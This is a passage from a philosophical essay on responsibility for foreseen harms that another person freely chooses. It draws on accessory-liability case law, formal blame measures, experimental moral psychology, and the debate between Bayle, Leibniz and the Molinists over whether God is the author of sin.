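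The Supreme Court held that the earlier cases had wrongly equated foresight with an intention to assist. Foresight is only evidence of that intention, though it can be strong evidence, according to the UK Supreme Court's (2016) press summary. Jogee's murder conviction could not stand, but the judges thought he was guilty of at least manslaughter. *The Demise of "Parasitic Accessorial Liability"* (2016) argues that the judges were making new law, not correcting a mistake, but the distinction between foreseeing and intending does not depend on that historical question.

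Carla foresaw the theft much more clearly than the rule required of Jogee. But an accessory must also have assisted or encouraged the crime, and the judgment says that even being at the scene does not necessarily prove either. Carla did nothing to help Ben, so her certainty does not make her an accessory. Her certainty would count heavily against her if she had given him a password.

The judges also distinguished intention from desire. Someone may supply a weapon to help a buyer commit a crime without caring whether the buyer ever uses it. So a person who knowingly helped a wrongdoer can't escape liability merely by saying they hoped nothing would come of it. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that encouragement had any effect, which would often be impossible in a crowd. This doesn't fit well with Gardner's view that encouragement makes someone complicit only if it actually encourages the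 wrongdoer, although he could say that the courts have only stopped demanding proof.

### Companies that know of misuse

American courts have faced the same question about businesses whose customers do harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services and did too little to remove it. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies had treated the group much like any other user. The complaint was mostly about their failure to stop the group from using their services, and the court found no separate duty to act that would have made this failure count as assistance.

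The companies knew that terrorists used their platforms, but the family did not claim that they knew about the nightclub attack. Carla, by contrast, knew who would steal, from whom and how. The court left room for liability in stronger cases, because it weighed how much a defendant knew against how much help they gave. But more precise foresight alone would not have given the companies a duty to act.

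In 2025 the court applied the same reasoning to gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying guns through dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The court unanimously held that the complaint did not plausibly show that the companies had aided those illegal sales, because being indifferent to what some dealers did was not the same as participating in it. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a copyright case, the court held that an internet provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving customers it knows will infringe. The provider must intend the infringement, as shown by its inducing the infringement or offering a service tailored to it.

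These rulings settle what counts as aiding under particular areas of American law, but they don't show that the suppliers did nothing wrong. Gardner answers the defence that the customers would only have bought elsewhere. He argues that an arms dealer's sales are his own to justify, and that he can justify them by the sales they prevent only if he makes them for that reason. Dealers who use this defence usually aren't selling in order to prevent other sales.

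### Whether an accomplice can blame the chooser

Suppose the adviser who silently watched the theft later says to Ben, "How could you do that to her?" Ben might answer, "You saw the form and let me." He would be challenging the adviser's standing to blame him, meaning the adviser's own right to do so. Ben would be no less guilty, and Ana could still blame them both.

Many philosophers think that people lose the standing to blame when they are involved in the wrong or when their blame is hypocritical. Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), argues that these two conditions are really one, because involvement removes a person's standing only when it shows a lack of commitment to the values that condemn the act. An adviser who kept quiet out of indifference to Ana has no standing to reproach Ben for the same indifference, but one who froze in fear and is ashamed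 of it may still have some.

The main objection is that involvement seems to matter even when the commitment is real. If the adviser cared about honesty but in a weak moment helped Ben plan the theft, then reproached him the next day, "You were in it with me" would seem a fair reply, whatever the adviser's values. Todd could say that the reproach sounds wrong because the adviser is leaving himself out of it. If the adviser said "We both did a terrible thing to her", Ben's reply would lose most of its force. This defence is plausible, but it makes standing depend on how the accomplice blames as well as on what he values.

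On Todd's view, a loss of standing also doesn't imply complicity. A man who has robbed other clients for years is in no position to lecture Ben about stealing, even if he had nothing to do with Ben's theft.

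## How large the foreseeing party's share is

If the total amount of blame isn't fixed, we can't find the adviser's share by subtracting Ana's from it. Computer scientists have proposed other ways to calculate the adviser's share, and psychologists have measured how much blame people assign.

### Counting changes

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern start from the idea that an event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, provided that the outcome would depend on the event if some other facts were different. They define the event's "degree of responsibility" as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause gets 0.

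The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one person's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Ana's loss in the consent case depended on both the adviser's request and her answer, so she and the adviser each have a degree of 1. Adding people lowers the degree only when they make one another's contributions unnecessary, as in the 11–0 vote. If four colleagues must all approve an investment, each still has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have stopped it. The degree is also the same for doing and allowing, so an adviser who only watches Ana sign has a degree of 1 if a word would have stopped her.

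Foresight affects a second measure, the "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. Suppose that ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The adviser saw a 76% chance that asking would lead to the loss, so their degree of blame is 0.76. Ana's is 0.80 if she had heard the odds. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have believed may matter more than what they did believe, so an adviser who never checked the odds would not automatically have a degree of blame of 0.

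They deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and don't present either number as a moral judgment. By their definition, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether the bombing was morally reprehensible would also require considering what else he could have done.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the first measure for ignoring how many ways a person can contribute to an outcome. In its example, players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. The first measure gives each player 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each player the average of what they add to the total across every order in which the players could join. Player 3 would then get 2/3 and the others 1/6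 each.

Ana and the adviser would each get half the responsibility, because either could have prevented the loss alone. But if a compliance officer could also have vetoed the investment, the adviser's share would fall to a third, even though the adviser knew and did the same things. This is another case of the pie model, which may be a sensible way to divide compensation but is a poor measure of blame.

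### Probability and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what they could have done instead. For each alternative, they calculate:

blameworthiness = (risk of harm from the act − risk from the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If the alternative would have been riskier, the first bracket counts as 0, and if it would have had a lower cost, the extra cost counts as 0. The person's score is the highest result for any alternative. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be greater than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less a given extra cost lowers the score.

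The cost term accounts for cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. His refusal raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't normally blame people for refusing to sacrifice their lives.

In the consent case, the risk of a loss was 0.76 if the adviser asked and 0 if not. Suppose not asking would have placed a burden of 10 on the adviser, on a scale where N is 100, perhaps because of an awkward conversation with a manager. The adviser's score is 0.76 × 0.9 = 0.684. If Ana had the same beliefs and could refuse with no burden, her score is 0.80.

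The two scores add up to 1.484, so they are not fractions of a whole, and Ana's higher score does not reduce the adviser's. If the adviser had misled Ana into reasonably believing that the risk was only 10%, her score would drop to 0.10 and the adviser's would stay at 0.684.

The third decimal place means very little because the adviser's score depends on N. It would be 0.38 with N at 20 and about 0.75 with N at 1,000. The ranking is more reliable, since Ana's 0.80 is higher than the adviser's score for any permitted N.

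In the watching case, the adviser could give a warning or freeze the account. A warning would cut the risk from 0.76 to 0.32. If it costs 2, it gives a score of 0.44 × 0.98, or about 0.43. Freezing the account would cut the risk to 0, but if it costs 50, it gives a score of only 0.76 × 0.5, or 0.38. The adviser gets the higher score, 0.43, mainly for not giving a warning.

The formula handles backups poorly. If a rival firm was certain to make Ana the same offer, with the same chance of success, the adviser would score 0, because not asking would not have lowered the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result, even for a man who deliberately poisons someone while a second person stands ready to ensure the death. They think it seems strange only because nobody in real life is ever certain of a backup. But the score then has the same flaw as the excuse of inevitability, since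 it nearly excuses two firms that each expect the other to act. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility avoids this because it can hold fixed the fact that the rival did nothing, so the adviser scores 1.

The 2018 paper discusses a similar problem in which fishermen all overfish because each expects the others to. It suggests scoring the group's blame as if the group were one agent and then dividing that blame among the members, but it does not settle how to divide it.

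The paper defines intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would still have planted it if Sibella had been safe, so he intends only Rufus's death. By this definition, as by the test for the two bombers, the adviser doesn't intend Ana's loss.

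The formula has no term for consent. If the adviser had invested Ana's money without asking her, the risk would have been 0.80 and, with the same cost, the score would have been 0.72. Getting her informed agreement lowers the score only to 0.684, entirely because she might have said no. Most people would think that permission matters much more than this small difference suggests. The formula therefore measures how much the adviser knowingly raised the risk of the loss, but not whether the loss wronged Ana.

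### Knowing how to prevent a harm

The logicians Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao ask only whether someone is to blame, not how much. In their first system, from *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a group is to blame if a harm occurred and the group had a strategy that would have prevented it.

Blaming everyone who had a way to prevent an outcome blames too many people, as an example in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) shows. A self-driving truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car could avoid a collision either by speeding up or by slowing down, depending on how fast the truck is going, which she can't tell. She slows down, and they collide. She isn't blameable, because she didn't know which choice would work. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would have known, so it would be blameable for the same mistake.

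In the revised system, a party is blameable if:

1. the harm occurred, and
2. the party could have done something that would have prevented the harm in every situation that it could not rule out.

An adviser who could have frozen Ana's account meets the second condition, but one who could only have warned her does not, because she might have ignored the warning. This would be true even if warnings worked 99 times out of 100.

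The definition also doesn't require the party to have foreseen the harm, though it does require knowing how to prevent it. An adviser who could freeze any account with one keystroke would be blameable for Ana's loss even if the adviser had never considered that she might invest. The logic therefore includes a strict version of premise 2 but omits premise 1.

*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) proposes that a party can also be blameable because it knew how somebody else could have prevented a harm. The example is the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969 by Prosenjit Poddar, who had told his psychiatrist at the University of California that he meant to murder her. In a simplified model, the danger is greatest in either October or November, and her parents can save her by taking her away in the right month. Only the university knows which month that is, so the university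 is blameable and the parents are not.

An adviser who can only give a warning is blameable in this second sense, because the adviser knew that Ana could have prevented the loss by refusing to sign. But the definition depends only on what the adviser knew, not on whether the adviser told Ana. It would apply equally to an adviser who begged her not to sign, so it identifies who could have warned her, whether or not they did.

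These logics do not represent probabilities, costs, intentions or consent. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) adds costs, so that its logic can express whether a group could have prevented a harm at no more than a given cost. More recent work, such as *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), is about groups that decide together or in turn.

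For the consent case, with Ana fully informed, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Adviser | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern, degree of blame | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, degree of blameworthiness | 0.684 | 0.80 |
| Naumov and Tao, with knowledge | Blameable | Blameable |

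### How knowledge affects ordinary blame

Chockler (2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But people also consider what someone knew and wanted, and how things turned out. Cushman (2008) found that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on the person's mental state, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the person caused the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score uses only the risks before the act, so it would be the same if Ana's investment had succeeded. In this respect it is closer to people's judgements of wrongness than to their judgements of blame.

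In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate the events in sequences that ended badly. People rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones. Later researchers also cite the study as evidence that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when it was foreseeable.

Knowledge can affect these ratings even when nobody intends any harm. In the three experiments of *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, people rated a person who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant person who did the same thing. In one experiment Gilbert describes, about a character called Julia, participants could imagine ways to avoid the bad outcome whether or not she had the knowledge, but when she had it, they thought of ways that were more under her control. So when people hear that the adviser foresaw the loss,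 they may also find it easier to think of things the adviser could have done, and may not treat premises 1 and 2 as separate.

### Separating foresight from intention

The most useful evidence on whether foresight matters apart from intention comes from *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017). The paper reports seven experiments, each with 480 American users of Mechanical Turk. Participants read one of six stories in which one person's act leads a second person to do something that kills a third. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a nut, which lands in a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up to avoid being scalded and knocks over the table, and another man falls to his death.

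The researchers varied what the first two people foresaw and intended. Participants rated each person's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

In the fourth experiment, the tourist only wanted to get rid of a bad nut, and either did or did not foresee that the businessman would jump up. Foresight raised the tourist's average from about 3.5 to about 4.0 without lowering the businessman's. The businessman's average was 4.1 when the tourist had foreseen his reaction and 3.9 otherwise, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tourist never foresaw the death, so the experiment tests only foresight of another person's choice.

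The later experiments added more foresight and intention. The second person either intended the death or only foresaw it as a side effect:

| The first person | First person's rating, if second only foresaw | Second person's rating, if second only foresaw | First person's rating, if second intended | Second person's rating, if second intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresaw the second person's act, but not the death | 4.45 | 4.02 | 3.86 | 5.83 |
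| Intended that act, but did not foresee the death | 5.43 | 3.59 | 4.95 | 5.47 |
| Intended that act and foresaw the death | 5.74 | 3.59 | 5.13 | 5.44 |
| Intended both | 6.30 | 3.74 | 6.11 | 4.87 |
| Intended both, and took control of the second person's mind | 6.50 | 3.22 | 6.50 | 3.63 |

The third row is closest to the case of the adviser in the consent example, who wants Ana to say yes and foresees the loss without intending it. Foreseeing the death raised the first person's rating by only 0.31 or 0.18 points over the second row. Intending the death raised it by another 0.56 or 0.98. The second and third rows come from different experiments, so the evidence that foresight has a small effect is only suggestive.

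Deliberately prompting the second person's act made a larger difference, about one point. This suggests that people might blame the adviser more for setting out to get Ana's agreement than for knowing what would follow. But the tourist who wanted the businessman to jump was trying to fluster him, which is already slightly nasty in a way that asking a client a question is not.

The table also gives some support to the voluntary intervention principle. In the first four rows, people rated the first person as less responsible if the second person intended the death, but by less than one point, and a first person who had foreseen the death still scored 5.13. The second person's rating fell most sharply when the first person took over their mind, for example with a drug that made the businessman want to kill. When he intended the death, this lowered his rating from 5.42 to 3.63 in the seventh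 experiment. Ana's adviser predicts her answer but doesn't control her mind, so these results give little reason to think the prediction makes her less responsible.

In all these stories, the victim is a third person who agreed to nothing, so they are more relevant to Stringer and Omar than to Ana, who risked her own savings.

### Whether more blame for one means less for the other

The person who acts last can also receive less blame when someone earlier in the chain intended the outcome. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) gave 78 people a story about industrial workers who raid a village and kill people during a food shortage that their government caused. In one version, the government planned the shortage to bring about the attack. In the other, it caused the shortage by accident and did not know what would happen. People blamed the workers less when the government had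 planned the attack (4.35 on average, against 5.32) and blamed the government more (6.27 against 5.05). The workers knew nothing about the plan, so their situation was the same in both versions.

A second study, with 334 people, makes it unlikely that this is a fixed amount of blame moving from the workers to the government. The government always planned to attack one village, and the workers attacked either that village or a different one. The workers received slightly less blame for attacking the chosen village (3.89 versus 4.27), while the government's blame hardly changed.

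Phillips and Shaw tested both explanations directly in a further study with 405 people and four stories. The reduction in blame for the person who acted last was associated with the belief that the other party had made that person do it, but not with how wrongly people thought the other party had acted. This is good evidence against the pie model as a description of how people think.

The studies are weaker evidence about foresight. In the first two, the government's foresight changed along with its intentions or the success of its plan, so neither study can show the effect of foresight alone.

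Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, studied two people who act together. In their story, Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, and Ben does so and kills her. Ninety British participants rated each man's blame from 0 to 100. With no limit on the total, they gave Ben an average of 91.0 and Adam 83.4. These add up to 174.4, so participants were not dividing 100 points of blame between the two. They also rated the men under an instruction to make the numbers add up to 100, which forced them to use the pie model. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* similarly reports that people assign more total blame when more people are involved.

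In a second study of 99 people, some participants read that Veronica survived the attack but died later, when her injured leg made her fall down the stairs. People rated both men as less causally responsible for this death and thought both had less reason to foresee it. But average responsibility ratings stayed above 75, and blame did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

A third study, with 136 people, varied whether each man intended Veronica to die. When Adam wanted her dead, people blamed him about as much as Ben (91.9 and 92.3). When he had only told Ben to "rough up" Veronica, they blamed him somewhat less than Ben (85.2 and 94.0). Ben's intentions did not significantly change how the two compared. But a death is also less foreseeable when Adam only tells Ben to rough her up, so Adam's lower rating could reflect either what he wanted or what he expected.

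A person can also be blamed less for acting through someone else even when they know what the other person will do. Phillips and Shaw describe earlier research in which people blamed someone less for pursuing a selfish end through an intermediary, even if that person had chosen the intermediary for that purpose. The lower risk that comes with an uncertain link can't explain this, because the person knew what the intermediary would do. If nothing else justifies the reduction, people who use intermediaries are blamed too little.

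### Judging the forecast after the harm

People can also err in the other direction and assign the adviser too large a share. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. When an act turned out badly, people thought the harm had been more probable and therefore judged the person more harshly. Someone who hears that Ana lost everything may likewise assume that the adviser must have been nearly certain she would. A written record of the adviser's 76% from before Ana signed would help correct that assumption, but it would also prove that the adviser had foreseen the loss.

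## God as the foreseeing party in the problem of evil

Ana's adviser was 76% sure that asking her would end with her savings gone, and could have stopped the loss only by making one of them worse off in some way. Most Christians, Jews and Muslims have traditionally held that God knows every sin before it happens and could prevent any of them without effort. Premises 1 and 2 therefore seem to be true of God, and premise 3 then implies that he is partly responsible for every murder. Yet the same traditions hold that the murderer alone is to blame.

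Philosophers today mostly use "the problem of evil" for the question of whether a perfectly good and all-powerful God can exist, given the evil in the world. Older writers more often took God's existence for granted and asked how he could avoid being "the author of sin". Their question is closer to the one about the adviser, because it concerns how far someone is responsible for another person's free choice.

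### Bayle's mother and the silk cord

Pierre Bayle (1647–1706), a French Protestant philosopher who lived in Rotterdam, wrote the best-known accusations against God. Many are in "Manicheans" and "Paulicians", two articles in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* about sects that believed in one good god and one evil one. Hickson (2013) explains in *Theodicy and Toleration in Bayle's Dictionary* that Bayle did not conclude that God is guilty, but claimed that Christians cannot answer the accusations by reason alone and must rely on scripture. Hickson thinks this was partly a plea for tolerance, since Christian churches had spent more than a century accusing one another of making God the author of sin.

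In "Paulicians", Bayle considers the reply that God let people sin because he would not interfere with their freedom. He compares God to a mother who has allowed her daughters to go to a ball. Any good mother would withdraw her permission if she learned for certain that they would be seduced there. A mother who let them go anyway, after urging them to be chaste and threatening to disown them if they weren't, would show that she cared little for either her daughters or chastity. Although the daughters choose freely, the excuse that she was respecting their freedom seems weak, because she was certain of the outcome and had a duty to look after them.

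In his later *Reply to the Questions of a Provincial*, Bayle describes a case in which the foreseeing party also supplies the means. He says that giving a man a silk cord, knowing for certain that he will freely strangle himself with it, is as sure a way of killing him as stabbing him. It may even be more malicious, he adds, because it leaves the victim with all the trouble and all the blame. Bayle also argues that because God gave people free will without their asking for it, God is more answerable for the results than if he had given in to their prayers. By this standard, the adviser who lifts Ana's spending lock at her request has an excuse that God lacks.

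Bayle also imagines gunpowder that can choose whether to ignite. In his view, someone who knows that it will choose to ignite at eight in the morning, and puts a flame to it then, causes the explosion as much as if the powder had no choice. Bayle thus rejects the voluntary intervention principle for anyone who foresees the choice, some 250 years before Hart and Honoré defended it.

The Arminians, a Protestant group, hoped to clear God of blame by saying that he had foreseen and permitted the first human sin but had not decreed it. The introduction to Bayle's *Dialogues of Maximus and Themistius* (2016), a translation of his last book, quotes his answer that the Arminians could hardly meet the objections they themselves raised against stricter Calvinists. Bayle thought that calling God's part "permission" did not settle whether he was to blame if he knew what would happen and could have stopped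 it.

### Leibniz on the duty to permit

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered these cases in his *Theodicy*, published in French in 1710. In *Leibniz and the Anti-Theodicy of Bayle*, Brogi (2016) reads the whole book as a running reply to Bayle, and notes that Leibniz avoided engaging Bayle directly on evil until after Bayle's death. In the English edition, *Theodicy* (1951), the complaint about unrequested free will is in section 120, the silk cord in section 121, and the gunpowder in section 132.

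Leibniz's defence was that God was right to permit sin. He did not argue, as he could have, that a free choice breaks the link between God and the sin. He accepted what Bayle said about the gunpowder, apart from some of the wording, and agreed in section 131 that a minister who ruins a faction by playing on its leaders' passions causes its ruin as much as if he had attacked it.

Leibniz explained what "permit" means by distinguishing two kinds of will in sections 22 to 25. An antecedent will is an inclination towards some good considered by itself, and a consequent will is the final decision after weighing everything. God's antecedent will is that nobody should sin. His consequent will is for the best possible world, which contains some sin. He does not want the sin for its own sake or as a means to anything, and permits it only because the best world includes it.

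Leibniz's main illustration, in section 24, is an officer guarding an important post at a dangerous time when two soldiers in the town set out to kill each other. The officer could stop them only by leaving his post, which would be a serious breach of duty, so he must let them fight. Leibniz thought that someone who could prevent another person's sin only by sinning is not an accessory to it. He believed that God is always in this position, because choosing a worse world would be a failure of wisdom and goodness. Leibniz can therefore accept premise 3, which exempts people who have no acceptable way to prevent a harm, and deny premise 2.

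Leibniz used the same idea to repair Descartes's comparison of God to a king who forbids duels but sends two enemies to the same town, knowing they will fight. In section 165, Leibniz says the king needs a reason that obliges him to let them meet. For example, the king may need both men in the army, and the absence of either might endanger the state.

Leibniz's answer to the silk cord is similar. Someone looking after another man's dagger should not return it if the owner is about to stab somebody. But if a judge does not believe the keeper's warning and orders the dagger returned, the keeper has to comply. No judge can give orders to God, but Leibniz thought that God's own wisdom plays that role. An answer in section 122 would also cover the mother. A mother's main concern is her children's welfare, whereas God has to care for the whole universe.

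Perfect foresight makes God look guilty, but it also helps this defence in one way. In section 25, Leibniz says that a queen may not permit a crime in order to save the state, because the crime is certain and the danger to the state is not. If the adviser let Ana lose everything for the sake of some larger good, he would likewise be gambling with her money. God would know that the good would follow, so he could rely on justifications that nobody else can safely use.

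The officer can't both guard the post and stop the fight, but an all-powerful God could. Leibniz acknowledged this difference, writing that the king permits the duel because his power is limited, whereas God permits sin because nobody could do better. The defence therefore depends on the claim that this is the best possible world, which Leibniz supported mainly by arguing that a perfect God would not have chosen any other. This may be enough for a believer asking whether Bayle's cases prove God guilty, but because it assumes that God is perfect, it doesn't help someone using those cases to decide whether God is good.

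If God is innocent because he chose the best world, the claim that he permits sin may seem unnecessary. Anderson (2015), in *Leibniz and Bayle on Divine Permission*, thinks it was unnecessary in a dialogue Leibniz wrote in the early 1670s but is needed in the *Theodicy*. Permission explains how God can choose a world containing sin without wanting the sin. But the mother in Bayle's example doesn't want her daughters seduced either, so this can't be the whole defence.

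Leibniz's calculation also covers the universe as a whole, not each person in it. He says in section 123 that some creatures had to suffer the evils and that we are those creatures. If this is true, it explains why a murder happened but gives the victim little reason to think God treated her fairly. The officer would face a similar complaint from a soldier's widow, but he could truthfully tell her that he could not have protected both her husband and the town.

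### Molina and the gun with free bullets

More than a century before Leibniz, Molina tried to use free choice to separate God from sin. McNabb (2018) summarises Molina's reasoning in *Super Mario Strikes Back*. Molina held that God keeps people and their powers in existence, and in this sense is a cause of everything they do. But he compared this to the power of the sun, which people need in order to do anything but which does not determine what they do. Because the sinner determines that, Molina denied that God is "in any way a cause of sin".

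This is not a good answer if God has middle knowledge, because he then knows what each person would freely do in each situation, not only that people might sin, and so he knows which situations to avoid. Leibniz repeats a biblical example that Molina's followers liked. David asked God whether the people of Keilah would hand him over to his enemy Saul if Saul besieged the town. God said that they would, so David left, and the betrayal never happened. David used one conditional to prevent this wrong, and Molina's God, who knows all such conditionals before he creates anyone, could have used them to prevent any wrong he chose.

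Molinists, as Molina's followers are called, usually say that God didn't make these conditionals true and had to work with the ones he found. They also think that their view is morally better than the kind of Calvinism on which God determines every choice, including the sinful ones. Welty (2019) denies this in *Molinist Gunslingers*, an essay that first came out in 2016. His argument, as McNabb sets it out, has two premises:

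1. If God's causation in Molinism is sufficiently like sufficient causation, Molinism inherits all of Calvinism's problems about the authorship of sin, responsibility and blame.
2. God's causation in Molinism is sufficiently like sufficient causation.
3. So Molinism inherits those problems.

A sufficient cause is one that guarantees its effect. Welty supports premise 2 by comparing two shootings. In the first, a man shoots and kills an innocent person with an ordinary gun, and is obviously to blame. In the second, his gun fires copies of Bullet Bill, the bullet with a face from the *Super Mario* video games. Welty supposes that each Bullet Bill is a person with free will, whose choices nothing determines. The man knows that if he fires three times, the first Bullet Bill will freely choose to kill Angie, the second Beth, and the third Caroline. He does so, and all three women die. Each Bullet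 Bill is guilty of murder, but Welty can't see how that makes the man any less responsible.

A Molinist might object that God, unlike the man with the ordinary gun, has to rely on facts he did not create about other people's choices. Welty answers, as Keathley (2018) explains in *Molinist Gunslingers Redux*, that the man did not create the laws of nature he relies on either, and nobody thinks this excuses him.

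Welty's case is close to Blomberg's, in which Stringer predicts that Omar will kill Mouzone if Omar hears the truth. The case against the person who acts first is stronger in Welty's version, because the man with the gun is certain of the outcome and also creates the killer. He seems as guilty as an ordinary murderer. It is less clear that God is like him, and Keathley disagrees with Welty on this point.

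### Whether God is like the gunman

Keathley accepts that the man who fires Bullet Bill is a murderer, like someone who hires a hit man, but argues that Welty has left out intentions. American law distinguishes a sting, in which the police give a suspect the chance to commit a crime he already intends, from entrapment, in which they put the intention into his head. Keathley thinks that a God who determined people's choices would be guilty of something like entrapment. In Molinism, the intention begins with the sinner, and God does not create people merely so that they will do the wrong he foresees.

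The comparison with a sting shows that the sinner is guilty, which Welty never denied, but it is less useful for clearing God. Police running a sting are supposed to arrest the suspect before anyone gets hurt. If they watched him murder a bystander, the fact that the murder was his idea would not excuse them.

A better reason for rejecting the analogy is that the man with the gun wants the women dead, and God presumably does not. But this difference matters only if God's purpose is good enough to justify what God foresees. If the man fired only because he enjoys the noise, he would be less wicked but still responsible for three deaths, because a pleasant noise doesn't justify them.

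Keathley's next example seems to recognise this. According to a disputed story, Churchill knew in advance that German bombers would attack Coventry, but did not defend the city because doing so would have revealed that Britain had broken the German codes. If the story were true, most people would hold Churchill less responsible than the bombers. But he would have had a strong reason to keep quiet, since he could not save both the city and the secret. God does not face such a choice, so Keathley needs to give some other reason for God's inaction, which is the question that Leibniz tried to answer.

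Keathley also objects that Welty's argument would apply to every traditional view on which God knows everything in advance. This may be true, but it is as much a reason to think that those views share a problem as to think that the argument is mistaken.

McNabb concedes the whole argument and accepts that God must be the author of sin, in the sense of having arranged for it to occur. He then argues that a Molinist can justify this better than a Calvinist can. His justification develops the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's *felix culpa* ("happy fault") view, which holds that the best possible worlds all contain God's becoming human and dying to save people from sin. Because people can't be saved from sin unless sin exists, God had a reason to permit it.

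McNabb adds that the rescue is much better if people freely leave God and freely return. He compares two versions of a *Super Mario* game, one in which the player cannot lose and one in which the player might lose but wins through skill. McNabb finds the second game greater and the player's victory more deserving of praise. A God who determined everyone's choices could offer only the first kind of game, so only Molinists can use this justification.

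Even if the second game is better, the player chose to buy it, whereas people in the real world did not choose to take part, and some suffer terribly from what others do. Bayle had already objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that rulers who secretly stirred up a rebellion to win glory by saving the kingdom from it would deserve the harshest condemnation. Leibniz replied in section 128 that God does not bring about disorder for the glory of ending it. McNabb therefore has to say not only that the rescue makes a better story, but also that it is good enough for the people who needed rescuing, including the victims of their sins.

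### Zimmerman on control by middle knowledge

Welty's argument adds to God's guilt without reducing the sinner's. The philosopher Dean Zimmerman, who rejects Molinism, gives an argument that could also remove the sinner's guilt, because it implies that people whom God controlled through middle knowledge would not be free. Bergmann (2024) presents and answers this argument in *Modest Molinism*.

Critics had long said that Molinism makes God a manipulator, who gets people to do what he has chosen by putting them in the right situations. Zimmerman makes the complaint more vivid with an example about specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang. He argues that Molinists must accept the possibility that a woman would freely tell the truth if the specks had lain in one pattern and freely lie if they had lain in another. God could then arrange the dust to get her to lie or to tell the truth.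 Zimmerman thinks Molinists must also accept a possible world in which God can control every possible choice of every possible person in this way. He finds it very hard to believe that people under such control would be free, but admits he can't prove they wouldn't be.

Bergmann divides this into two objections. The first is that the dust has nothing to do with the choice. He answers that a Molinist can agree and hold that God can guide a free choice only through things that affect the person's mind. Dust from before the Big Bang does not affect it, so God could not use it.

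The other objection is that nobody can be free under such extensive control, whatever means God uses. Bergmann replies that a person who would freely do something in a certain situation can also refrain, and if she did, the conditional that God relied on would have been false. He also thinks that control over every possible choice threatens freedom no more than control over a single one. In the Gospel of Luke, a man gives up his donkey when the disciples tell him that the Lord needs it, as Jesus apparently knew he would. If that man was free, Bergmann says, people whom God could guide in all their choices would be free too.

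These answers reasonably defend human freedom. Omar can be both free and predictable, and it is hard to see why a perfect prediction would take away his freedom if a very good one does not. But they do not defend God against Welty's argument, because Welty's Bullet Bills are free by definition.

Bergmann also objects to the word "manipulation" because it suggests bad motives and a lack of respect, whereas God would use his control for people's good. This is easy to accept about the donkey, but harder to accept if God knows that a man will freely murder a stranger should the two meet on a certain road, and lets them meet. We can call this control benign only if we have a reason why the murder was worth permitting. A critic of Molinism could grant that God's motives are good in general and still ask what the reason was in this case.

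### Freedom as a reason not to prevent

The reason usually proposed is freedom itself. In its strongest modern version, the free will defence is that God could not have something valuable without some sin, and that this can justify him in not preventing it. The defence does not require that God was unable to stop any particular sin.

In 1955, J. L. Mackie asked why an all-powerful God did not create people who would always freely do right, since there is nothing contradictory in the idea of such people. Plantinga replied in *The Nature of Necessity* (1974) that it may not have been up to God. His argument runs roughly as follows:

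1. God can create free people and choose their situations, but he can't make them freely choose one thing over another, because then they would not be free.
2. It is possible that every person God could have created would freely do at least one wrong thing in any world where God left them free to do right and wrong. Plantinga calls this condition "transworld depravity".
3. If so, God could not have created a world in which free people did moral good and nobody ever did wrong.
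4. A world with free people who do both may be valuable enough to be worth creating.
5. So a good and all-powerful God could have had a sufficient reason to permit wrongdoing.

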